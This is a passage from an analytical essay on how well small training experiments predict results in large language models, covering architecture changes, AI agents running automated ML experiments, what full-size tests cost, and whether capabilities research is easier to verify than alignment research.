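Tencent's version lost more than 6 points at both 1.2 and 3 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method does not help ordinary models of that size, but Moonshot saw gains in smaller models, so the implementation is the first thing to check. The two differences described earlier, in the starting values of w and the scaling of the scores, don't explain the failure well. Moonshot's w starts at zero, so all contributions begin with equal weight. An equal average is the ordinary sum divided by a constant, which the normalization at the start of each sublayer removes, so the network begins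 as an ordinary Transformer. With Tencent's settings, the starting scores are only about 0.02, so the weights are also almost equal. If those weights then barely changed, the model should have performed about as well as the baseline.

A more serious difference may be what the model averages. Moonshot averages each sublayer's own contribution. Zhao and colleagues describe their v_i as "the output of layer i", which could instead mean the accumulated signal after that layer. If so, each average would contain earlier averages. With equal weights, the token embedding would keep half of the weight at every depth, and the tenth layer's contribution would fall to 1/132 in all later layers, which could easily ruin a model. Zhao and colleagues report that they checked their code line by line against the paper, so this remains a guess until someone examines the code.

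The outside model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* uses the block version, with four Transformer layers per block. Its developers kept a learned scaling step in the method because it improved results in their own experiments.

Kimi K3 uses attention residuals at 2.8 trillion parameters, but nobody outside Moonshot can tell whether they kept their 1.25-fold gain, because no otherwise identical model without them has been published. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* relays Moonshot's statement that training was about 2.5 times as efficient as for its predecessor. The company credits the residuals together with linear attention, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training recipes. If the residuals did keep their gain, they would account for about a quarter of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

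### PaLM's parallel layers: a cost that disappeared

Small models can also make a change look worse than it is. In an ordinary Transformer layer, the feedforward sublayer waits for the result of attention. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, describes a layer in which both work on the same input:

Ordinary: y = x + FF(Norm(x + Attn(Norm(x))))

Parallel: y = x + Attn(Norm(x)) + FF(Norm(x))

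The parallel form made training about 15% faster at large sizes, because the chips could combine some of the matrix multiplications. It slightly reduced quality in a model with 8 billion parameters, but not in one with 62 billion. Google extrapolated that it wouldn't reduce quality at 540 billion either, and used it. A larger model has more layers, so losing some sequential steps may affect it less. A team with only the 8-billion-parameter result might well have decided that the extra speed didn't justify the small loss of quality.

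PaLM's loss spiked about 20 times during the largest run, at irregular intervals, which had not happened with the smaller models. To keep the run going, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data. The same batches caused no spike when the team trained on them from a different checkpoint, so the batches alone did not explain the problem, and Google did not find the cause.

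### How far this evidence reaches

As with the adoption of Muon, a single large run shows that a method works at that size, but not how much it helps. The table gives the total parameters of the largest model each developer reported both with and without the method, and of the model the developer went on to train.

| Modification | Largest published comparison | Model trained afterwards | Ratio |
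|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (MiniMax M3) | 109 billion | 428 billion | 4 |
| Parallel layers (PaLM) | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 |
| Smaller, more numerous experts (MiniMax M2) | 17.8 billion | 230 billion | 13 |
| Attention residuals (Kimi K3) | 48 billion | 2.8 trillion | 58 |
| Constrained hyper-connections (DeepSeek-V4) | 27 billion | 1.6 trillion | 59 |
| Clipping of attention weights (Kimi K2) | 3 billion | 1 trillion | about 350 |

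The difference in computation is usually larger, because developers also train the final model on more text. In MiniMax's test on 500 billion tokens, smaller experts raised the score on MATH from 19.6 to 24.1. By the 6ND rule, training M2 took nearly 300 times as much computation as that test. Developers evidently trust their scaling experiments enough to risk a large run on them, but they too are extrapolating from smaller runs.

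Only MiniMax's sliding-window test had a control at the full size of the final model. This was feasible because the company converted existing models instead of training new ones from scratch, but it left unclear whether the design or the conversion had failed.

The published record is also selective. A company that releases a model has reason to report the changes that went into it, with scores, and little reason to document the ideas it dropped. Sun usefully admits a weakness in the company's earlier model, but also defends the design of the new one and gives no numbers for the central failure. Readers can't tell how many other ideas looked good in small models and were then dropped without a report.

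Even these runs are well below frontier scale. By the 6ND rule, Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took about 10^25, which is roughly a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. An instability that compounds with depth, or a weakness that shows only once a model is good enough at the task, could still appear when compute grows by another factor of 50 or more.

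## Improvements found by AI agents in small experiments

AI agents can now run hundreds of training experiments without supervision, nearly all of them on small models. The agents find many more small-scale gains than people working by hand, but these gains may not carry over to larger models.

In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an agent receives a simplified program for training a language model on a single GPU and a text file of instructions written by a person. It may change anything in the training script, including the architecture, the optimizer and the batch size, but not the file that prepares the data and measures the result. After each change, it trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the loss on held-out text, in bits per byte. The agent keeps the change if the loss has fallen and otherwise returns to the previous version. At 12 experiments an hour, it runs about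 100 in a night.

### What a search selects for

A loop like this keeps some changes by luck. Suppose that an agent tries 700 changes, none of which has any real effect, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. Counting the baseline as the first run, the kth run sets a new record with probability 1/k, so the expected number of accepted changes is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

The final version would seem better than the average baseline run by about 3.1 standard deviations of the noise floor. Using the same random seed for every run does not prevent this, because almost any code change makes training proceed slightly differently.

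Removing the accepted changes one at a time and retraining can show which ones were accepted by luck. The AI company Prime Intellect did this after long agent searches on a benchmark that counts the training steps a small model needs to reach a fixed loss. Its most thorough round, which also retuned some hyperparameters, lowered the record by about 20 steps because some of the accepted changes were harmful. These checks made up only about 5% of all its runs.

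Some changes really do work, but only in the setting where the agent found them, and repeating the experiment there won't reveal this limit. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes a 10.5-hour autoresearch session that lowered the loss by 2.82%. The largest single gain came from halving the batch size, which gives a model more updates in a five-minute training run. Larger models often need larger batches. According to the *Leaderboard* for nanochat, the training program that autoresearch simplifies, Karpathy had tuned a batch of half a million tokens on a 12-layer model and later found that a 26-layer model did better with a million. He replaced the fixed number with a formula that sets the batch size from the model's depth.

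### Karpathy's 20 changes

Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, has published the clearest case of changes found by an AI agent that also worked in a larger model. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. That is more than three times as many as luck alone would produce in the example above. The search used a private version of autoresearch on nanochat's 12-layer model (about 286 million parameters). Karpathy then applied the changes to the 24-layer model (about 1.3 billion parameters).

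The leaderboard measures how long eight Nvidia H100 GPUs take to train a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on CORE, an average score over 22 tasks. The agent's changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Most of the reduction came from training on about 8% less text, and the rest from processing the text slightly faster.

Repeated runs make this result fairly convincing. The average CORE score rose from 0.257 over seven runs to 0.269 over five, although the new models were trained on less text. If both sets of runs varied equally, the difference is about four standard errors. Validation loss also improved slightly, from 0.71854 to 0.71808. The loss kept Karpathy from shortening the run further, though the CORE score alone would have allowed it.

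The agent's search method may also have helped. The newsletter Latent Space reports that Karpathy described the roughly 20 changes as additive. The agent tests each change on top of the ones it has already kept, so its total is less inflated by the kind of overlap Gundlach and colleagues found between gains.

The total gain from the agent's 20 changes is still modest. Six days before the agent's record, switching to a text dataset suggested by a contributor cut training time by about 27%, more than twice the reduction from the agent's changes combined. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success.

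Kahn also reports the objection that autoresearch mostly rediscovers AutoML, the automated tuning that companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that older methods were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. An agent can find changes outside a fixed list of settings, but that also gives it more ways to overfit to a five-minute test.

### Ten-minute programs in one-hour runs

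Karpathy's test made the model larger, while Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, tested whether gains from short training runs last in longer ones. They gave several agent systems a reference program for training a 50-million-parameter model. Each search allowed up to 100 ten-minute experiments on one GPU, all with the same random seed. Each search had one of nine targets, such as using less memory or less training text, while keeping the loss below 1.05 bits per byte.

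The team then trained six of the winning programs for 60 minutes without further changes, alongside the reference. The savings in the table show how much less time, text or updates each program used in its first 30 minutes than the reference needed to reach the same loss.

| Target of the search | Agent system | Saving at 30 minutes | Ahead of the reference until | Loss at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
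| Training time | Sequential Search | 28.5% | 44 minutes | 0.9662 |
| Training time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 46 minutes | 0.9647 |
| Training text | GEAR | 43.3% | 51 minutes | 0.9478 |
| Training text | Sequential Search | 34.4% | 42 minutes | 0.9765 |
| Number of updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | not given | 0.9409 |
| Number of updates | Sequential Search | 39.6% | not given | 0.9365 |
| None (reference) | | | | 0.9295 |

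Chen and colleagues emphasize that the advantages lasted four to five times as long as the original ten-minute runs. But all six programs finished behind the reference, and the main reason seems to be the learning rate.

The search for shorter training time rewarded programs for reaching a loss below 1.05 as early as possible. Loss usually drops quickly when the learning rate falls, so an agent can pass this threshold sooner by finishing the decay early. With Claude Opus 5 as the agent, AutoScientists produced a program that passed it after 240 of the 600 seconds, or 40% of the run. In the one-hour test, the learning rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, also 40% of the run, apparently because the agent had written the schedule as a share of the available time. The model could not learn anything more at a learning rate of zero, so its loss was the same after 60 minutes as after 30.

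The learning-rate schedules may also have exaggerated the early lead. At 30 minutes, the AutoScientists and GEAR programs had finished lowering their learning rates, while the reference probably had not. The reference's loss fell steeply, by 0.030, in its last 12 minutes, which suggests that its learning rate decayed late. A fairer test would compare each program with a reference whose schedule also ended at 30 minutes.

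The underlying ideas did better than the finished programs. Chen and colleagues collected the agents' discoveries and let an agent choose, adapt and combine them in a new search with one-hour runs. The resulting model reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for a reference model with the same number of parameters. With equal computation, its training loss was 2.8% lower than the reference's. So some of the ideas were useful in runs longer than ten minutes, but the agent had to search again at the longer duration to benefit from them.

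### Data recipes and a strong baseline

Agents can also search for better training data. In *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs, or recipes, that select about 2.6% of the documents in a 400-billion-token collection. The recipes used features such as length, repetitiveness and how well a small language model predicts the text. The search covered 1,200 recipes, half aiming for lower loss and half for a higher CORE score. To reduce noise, the team trained four 125-million-parameter models with different seeds on each recipe's selection. It then tested the best recipe for each goal, without retuning, on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

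Meng and colleagues conclude that the recipes carry over to larger models. At every size, the recipe optimized for loss gave a lower loss than the three human-designed selection methods. At 1.3 billion parameters, its loss was 0.7065, compared with 0.7124 for the best of the three. But those methods were weak baselines, since picking documents at random from the already filtered collection gave a lower loss than any of them. The next table compares AutoData's recipes with random selection.

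| Parameters | Recipe found for loss: change in loss (lower is better) | Recipe found for CORE: change in CORE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | −0.0009 | +0.010 |
| 286 million | −0.0004 | +0.003 |
| 537 million | −0.0004 | −0.004 |
| 897 million | +0.0003 | +0.003 |
| 1.3 billion | +0.0010 | +0.012 |

The small gain in loss disappeared by 897 million parameters. The paper states that AutoData had the best loss at every size up to and including 897 million, but at that size only the recipe found for CORE did, and a developer would have had to see the results before choosing it. Loss also favors random selection, because the held-out text comes from the same collection as the training documents and random documents resemble it most closely.

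CORE is a fairer measure of a change in data, but it is noisy. At 1.3 billion parameters, the gain of 0.012 is only about one and a half standard errors. Noise is an even bigger problem during the search. Given the variation between seeds at 125 million parameters, the best of 600 useless recipes would score about 0.010 above average by chance, even after averaging four runs. The recipe's high search score is therefore weak evidence that it works. The separate tests at larger sizes are much more informative, and they show a possible benefit that does not change steadily with size.

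### Settings that reversed

A language-model agent had to reverse some of its small-scale conclusions after applying them in a larger image-classification experiment. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) gave one agent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours to improve an unusual vision transformer. The agent first worked on models with about 5.8 million parameters that sorted images into 10 classes, then on models with 22 million parameters and 100 classes.

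Three settings had the opposite effect in the second experiment: mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels; label smoothing, which trains the model to give the right answer a probability slightly below 100%; and drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the network during training.

| Setting | Effect of using it, 5.8 million parameters | Effect of using it, 22 million parameters |
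|---|---|---|
| Mixup | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Label smoothing | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Drop-path | −0.46 points | +0.60 points |

All three are meant to keep a model from fitting its training examples too closely, a problem that tends to grow with model size. But the task also changed to one with more classes (100), so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the reversal was due to size. Some of the differences, especially the 0.13 points for label smoothing, may also be noise.

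The agent rechecked these settings only after the researchers told it to retune the training recipe at the new scale, and it then needed several experiments to recover. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest recording the model size and dataset behind each accepted change, and automatically retesting the most important changes when either one is different. This would be easy to add to a system like autoresearch, but each retest uses computation that could go to testing new ideas.

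The same study shows a weakness of keeping only changes that help immediately. The agent always built on its current best version and never returned to an abandoned one, even when progress had stalled. Near the end, it wrote that it should try a fundamentally different kind of operation, but then proposed another variation on the one it had been using. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this caution to the rule for accepting changes. Such a rule would probably miss combinations like small initialization and its two repairs, which helped much more together than separately.

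### From small tests to production models

The models in these studies are very far from the frontier:

| Search | Scale of the search | Largest test | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch | 286 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | 4.5 times the parameters |
| Auto-Research Arena | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 6 times the training time |
| AutoData | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | 10 times the parameters |
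| Image classification | 5.8 million parameters | 22 million parameters | 3.8 times the parameters |

Alignment methods found by AI agents have also held up across similar increases in scale. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that methods agents developed in 30-minute runs still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

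AutoData's largest models took roughly 250 times as much computation as the models in its search. On a logarithmic scale, that increase covers about a quarter of the distance from the search to Grok 4, which took around ten million times as much computation as the largest nanochat models and about a billion times as much as Auto-Research Arena's one-hour runs.

Frontier laboratories can test ideas on much larger models. According to Kahn, Karpathy expects all these laboratories to have groups of agents tune small models, then test the best ideas on larger and larger ones. The laboratories mostly publish information about how much work agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the use of agents, researchers' time, changes to code and the number of experiments. None of these measures can show whether a particular change found by an agent improved a production model. No laboratory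 appears to have published a case in which it followed a change to the training method from an agent's small experiment to a production model and measured the gain at each size.

Anthropic publishes results from a test in which it asks each of its models to speed up code that trains a small model, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. Claude Opus 4 made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Such a large speedup is possible only if the original code was inefficient, and production code leaves much less room for improvement. METR similarly noted in July 2026 that agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve highly optimized frontier algorithms.

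Agents also seem better at accumulating small gains than at finding large ones. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

Transfer to larger models is less of a problem for agent-written kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic. In April 2026, METR cited faster kernels from two AI systems, AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, as examples of autonomous contributions to AI research. A kernel that performs the same calculation faster should barely change what the model learns. Engineers can compare its output with the old kernel's and time it on matrices of the size a production model uses, without training the model.

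## What a full test costs and who can pay for it

An engineer can check a faster kernel without training a model, but checking a new architecture or optimizer requires paying for training runs. Companies rarely publish the price of a single run, but the 6ND rule and one published figure are enough for a reasonable estimate.

### From FLOP to dollars

Allen-Zhu estimates that training an 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 40,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours and costs roughly $100,000. The run takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so a dollar buys about 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. The table applies that rate to other runs. Its last column gives the price of testing 20 modifications with three random seeds each, excluding the baseline runs. All dollar figures are estimates.

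| Training run | FLOP | One run | 20 modifications, 3 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's smaller models (1.2 billion parameters, 23 billion tokens) | 1.7 × 10^20 | $350 | $21,000 |
| Allen-Zhu's largest models (8 billion, 1 trillion tokens) | 4.8 × 10^22 | $100,000 | $6 million |
| MiniMax's sparse-attention comparison (6 billion active, 3 trillion tokens) | 1.1 × 10^23 | $225,000 | $13.5 million |
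| MiniMax M2 (9.8 billion active, 29.2 trillion tokens) | 1.7 × 10^24 | $3.6 million | $215 million |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | $210 million | $12.5 billion |
| A run the size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | $1 billion | $62 billion |

The rate itself could be off by a factor of two or more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars with this formula:

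cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed (its maximum operations per second) that a training run achieves. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 15–35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With their figure for peak speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. Allen-Zhu's numbers work out to a utilization of about 34% at $2.50 per chip-hour, so the costs in the table are nearer the low end of that range. Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP because the chips spend much of their time generating text, which they do less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilization for it in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, which would make each operation roughly two to seven times as expensive as in pretraining.

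A full-size control run is also hard to justify as an investment. A modification with a compute-equivalent gain of G saves a share 1 − 1/G of the training cost. On a $210 million run, a gain of 1.2 saves $35 million, a gain of 2 saves $105 million and a gain of 10 saves $189 million. The control costs another $210 million, which is more than any modification could save on a single model. It could pay off if the developer used the result in several later models. But if those models are five times larger, the developer still has to extrapolate from the test, as with any smaller experiment.

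Testing in stages is much cheaper. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 ideas at 10^20 FLOP, the best 100 at 10^22 and the best ten at 10^24, with one run each. The three stages would cost about $0.2 million, $2 million and $21 million, which adds up to 11% of the cost of a final run at 10^26. Nearly all the money goes to the last ten tests, and even those each use only a hundredth of the final run's compute. Frontier laboratories therefore also extrapolate, though from larger experiments than anyone else can run.

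### How laboratories divide their computation

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research computing went to the final training runs of released models. The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are based on documents they filed before going public in January 2026.

| Company and period | Spending on R&D computation | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
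| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes tests of modifications, but also generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. Chips also sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, while people fix bugs or wait for results, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on its video model Hailuo, whose training cost is very uncertain. Leaving Hailuo out of the final runs lowers their share to about 12%, though Denain and Wu could not remove the cost of the research behind it from the total.

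Even so, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing in 2024 as on its final runs. A third of that other spending would have paid for about 300 experiments, each costing 1% as much as all the final runs together.

Budgets have grown quickly since then. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D computation in 2025, compared with $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on all computation and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI had capacity equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2025 and split its computation that year roughly evenly between research and customers' use. OpenAI also committed to spend about $50 billion on computation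 in 2026, according to the same source. None of these totals separates experiments from final runs.

The $12.5 billion test looks less absurd next to OpenAI's budget for 2026, since it would take a quarter of it. If half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 had worked as efficiently as Allen-Zhu's, the company could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days and all 60 runs in eight months, but it would have had to stop all other research for that time. With runs as large as Grok 4's, the test would have taken more than three years.

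A leading laboratory can therefore afford an occasional control at 10^26 FLOP, which is more compute than most Claude models released in 2026 took. It can't afford to check every idea that way. The largest runs are also several times bigger than such a control.

### What outsiders can afford

Allen-Zhu describes training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens as academic scale. Such a run costs about $1,600 at the rate above, so a university group can repeat it many times. But at this scale, the gain from Canon layers was lost in the noise. It became visible in 64 larger runs, which Allen-Zhu carried out at Meta. Those runs would cost nearly $3 million in total, not counting the search for good learning rates.

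The largest test by an open project is Marin 535B-A23B, a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Marin began at Stanford University and now belongs to Open Athena, and it publishes its code, data and failed experiments as it works. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the planned training at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, over roughly three months on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. That much compute would cost $5.6 million at Allen-Zhu's rate. As a rough check, 792 chips running for three months is 1.7 million chip-hours, or about $5 million at $3 an hour. These chips are newer than the ones Denain and Wu priced and probably cost more to rent.

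Marin could not have paid for this training run from an ordinary research grant. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computation, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Marin's team is small, though it grew from one full-time employee to ten in a year, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026).

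With money for only one large run, the team settled nearly everything in smaller ones:

- For the architecture and training settings, it trained a scale ladder of four models with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters. Huxiu reports that the ladder used about 1% of the final run's computation, or some $56,000 worth. It exposed abnormal gradients, and the team added a penalty on extreme output scores to prevent divergence.
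- For the training text, it ran just over 1,000 small experiments with different mixtures. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, describes how the team sorted documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, then fitted a regression that estimates benchmark scores from the share of each group.
- For the learning rate, it used a formula fitted to earlier runs. According to the version in Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, a hundredfold increase in training text lowers the best rate by a factor of about five if nothing else changes.

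Since the whole ladder took only 1% of the computation, its largest model took at least a hundred times less computation to train than the final one. The team had some reason to trust extrapolating that far. Hall reports that the team's scaling laws for an earlier family of models predicted the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%, and that a mixture-of-experts run of 10^23 FLOP ended within 1% of the loss the team had published in advance. Open Athena also published a prediction for the 535-billion-parameter model before training finished, so the team can't adjust it after seeing the result.

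These forecasts are accurate, but an error of 1% is still large for judging a single modification. With the scaling exponent of 0.05 from the first section, a 1% change in loss is equivalent to using about 1.2 times the computation, which is the size of the gains that Amodei says companies find frequently. A 0.2% change is equivalent to only 1.04 times the computation. The forecasts also apply to a complete recipe. Marin's architecture includes short convolutions like those in Canon layers, Muon with Hyperball, and about a dozen other notable choices, and there is no second 535-billion-parameter model that omits just one of them for comparison. Dial describes the design as a mixture of experiments and judgment calls.

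Smaller companies fall between Marin and the frontier in spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. A company with less money can try to copy what the leaders have already tested. But MiniMax and Z.ai don't devote most of their research computing to final runs, which suggests that copying hasn't replaced their own experiments. One advantage of being smaller is that a failed gamble on an unusual design costs them far less than it would cost Anthropic or OpenAI.

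### Did the biggest advances need big experiments?

How much these differences in budget matter depends on what researchers can learn only from large tests. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the paper behind Josephson's essay, that the most valuable advances have been compute-dependent. From published results, they estimate compute-equivalent gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer, 7 to 11 for mixtures of experts and 4.8 to 7 for sparse attention. Their compute-independent examples have much smaller gains, 1.7 for rotary position encoding and 1.67 for layer normalization. Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

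The paper's own source for the Transformer points the other way. It takes the gain of 20 to 50 from the original 2017 experiments on translation, in which the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP and the larger one 2.3 × 10^19. At today's prices those runs would cost about $7 and $50. Researchers also first demonstrated mixtures of experts for language and multi-query attention at around 10^19 FLOP. The versions in current models may owe a lot to larger experiments, but the ideas were already recognizable as good ones in very small runs. (Three famous successes are a biased sample, of course. A large gain is easier to spot early than a small one.)

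Multi-query attention is the weakest example of an advance that needs scale. Anyone can calculate its memory saving without training a model. If 16 attention heads share one set of keys and values, the keys and values take up a sixteenth of the space. Sanderson and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 result in which it made the text-generating part of a small translation model 12 times faster.

They also ran their own tests, on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, because they could not afford larger ones. Each model trained for 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the baseline needed to reach its final loss by the number the modified model needed to reach that loss. If the modified model never reached it, they used the modified model's best loss as the target for both.

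| Modification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues read the first two rows as advances that start to work as computation grows. But two sizes so close together are weak evidence, and some of the numbers conflict. At 110 million parameters, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542. It must therefore have matched the baseline's final loss before the end of training, so its gain, as the paper defines it, should be above 1. Multi-query attention has the same problem, with a loss of 3.535, though that difference is within the noise. FlashAttention lowered the loss by 0.010 at this size, but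 it shouldn't affect the loss, because it does the same calculation as ordinary attention in a faster order. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful to clearly useful between the two sizes, which would support the paper's thesis better than the gain it reports.

The last three rows cover the supposedly compute-independent advances. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which should worry anyone who relies on small tests. Part of the decline may come from the fixed number of steps, which left the larger model with less training for its size. The experiment can't show whether the gain would have levelled off.

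The distinction between dependent and independent advances also leaves out whether small runs can predict a large gain, which matters most for the cost of research. Small runs can do this even when the size of the gain changes with scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation even in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, so a researcher who had measured that trend would have expected a large advantage at larger scales. Extrapolating it over five further orders of magnitude is risky, as Epoch AI points out, but a few intermediate runs would reduce the risk at a small fraction of the price of a full test. Large experiments are necessary only for gains that are undetectable or negative in small runs and whose trend nobody can measure there.

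### What five researchers expected

People who work at the leading companies disagree about how far small experiments can go. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, had replaced every worker at their company, while computing power kept growing as before. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more ideas would not help much.

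The interviewers also asked how much faster experiments would go if the AI workers ran them at smaller scales wherever possible. The researchers' overall forecasts covered periods of 3 to 60 years of normal progress. The last column shows each researcher's forecasts as a speedup.

| Researcher | Speedup from smaller experiments | Overall speedup of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.5 to 3 times |
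| 2 | More than from fixing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 10 times | 20 times |
| 4 | "massively speeds things up" | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 15–20% | 3 to 10 times |

The interviewees' answers ranged from 5% to tenfold, and that spread is the most informative result. One researcher warned that many small experiments have limited value if their results don't carry over to larger scales. The interviewers spoke to only five people, all of whom they already knew, so the answers can't represent the field. The interviews also took place before AI agents could run long series of experiments. But the five had seen the companies' unpublished results and still disagreed.

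### Have large experiments become scarcer?

Economists have a standard way to describe a bottleneck like this one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is computation and L is research labor, all set to 1 today. ρ describes how easily labor can replace computation. If ρ is negative, the term with L vanishes as labor alone grows without limit, and the pace stays below 2^(−1/ρ). Estimates of ρ from other industries are as low as −1.2. A value of −0.4 gives a ceiling of about 6 times today's pace, and −0.2 gives 32 times. Forethought expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly because researchers can shrink their experiments, while factory managers can't shrink their machines. As algorithms improve, the same chips can also run more experiments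 on models of a given ability.

Forethought uses the historical record to answer the objection that only near-frontier experiments matter, for example those using at least 1% of a laboratory's computation, and that better algorithms don't increase their number. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed, and there is no obvious sign that it has.

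But a company's own budget limits its experiments, and the leading companies' budgets grew along with their runs. A company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size. Recent growth rates give very different results for the world's new chips and for one company's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs are growing about fivefold a year and the computing power of newly sold AI chips about 2.5-fold. At those rates, the number of frontier-size runs that a year's new chips could perform halves annually, falling to a thirty-second of its starting level after five years. OpenAI's capacity, however, roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the number of such runs its chips could perform would fall by only a fifth a year, to about a third after five years. Epoch AI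 estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier.

Near-frontier experiments have probably become much scarcer worldwide, but only somewhat scarcer inside the companies that make the largest models. Josephson adds that a "small" experiment at these companies may now use hundreds of H100s. One percent of a 10^26 FLOP run is 10^24 FLOP, more than half the compute MiniMax used for all of M2. Runs of that size could reveal many gains that no university would find.

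It is also hard to tell whether progress slowed. Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed for a given ability. They range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and Epoch's own best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The rate of discovery could easily halve without showing up in estimates this rough. Gundlach and colleagues also found that old ideas such as the Transformer become more valuable as models grow. If so, measured progress could stay fast for years after new ideas had become rarer.

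## Does this weaken the claim that capabilities research is easier to verify?

Capabilities results may be harder to check than people often assume, because small experiments can mislead and large ones can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This matters for the common worry that AI systems doing AI research will speed up capabilities work before they speed up alignment work, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. That worry is usually based on the claim that capabilities results are easier to check.

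### Where the claim comes from

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, compares fields by how people judge their work. In what he calls "number go up" research, people mainly check whether a score, such as pretraining loss, improved. In normal science, such as biology, researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but new experiments keep correcting their judgment. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can only think and argue. Capabilities research has many scores to improve. Carlsmith regards much alignment research as normal science, but some of it is conceptual, including the overall argument that a system is safe. People have a poor record of settling conceptual questions.

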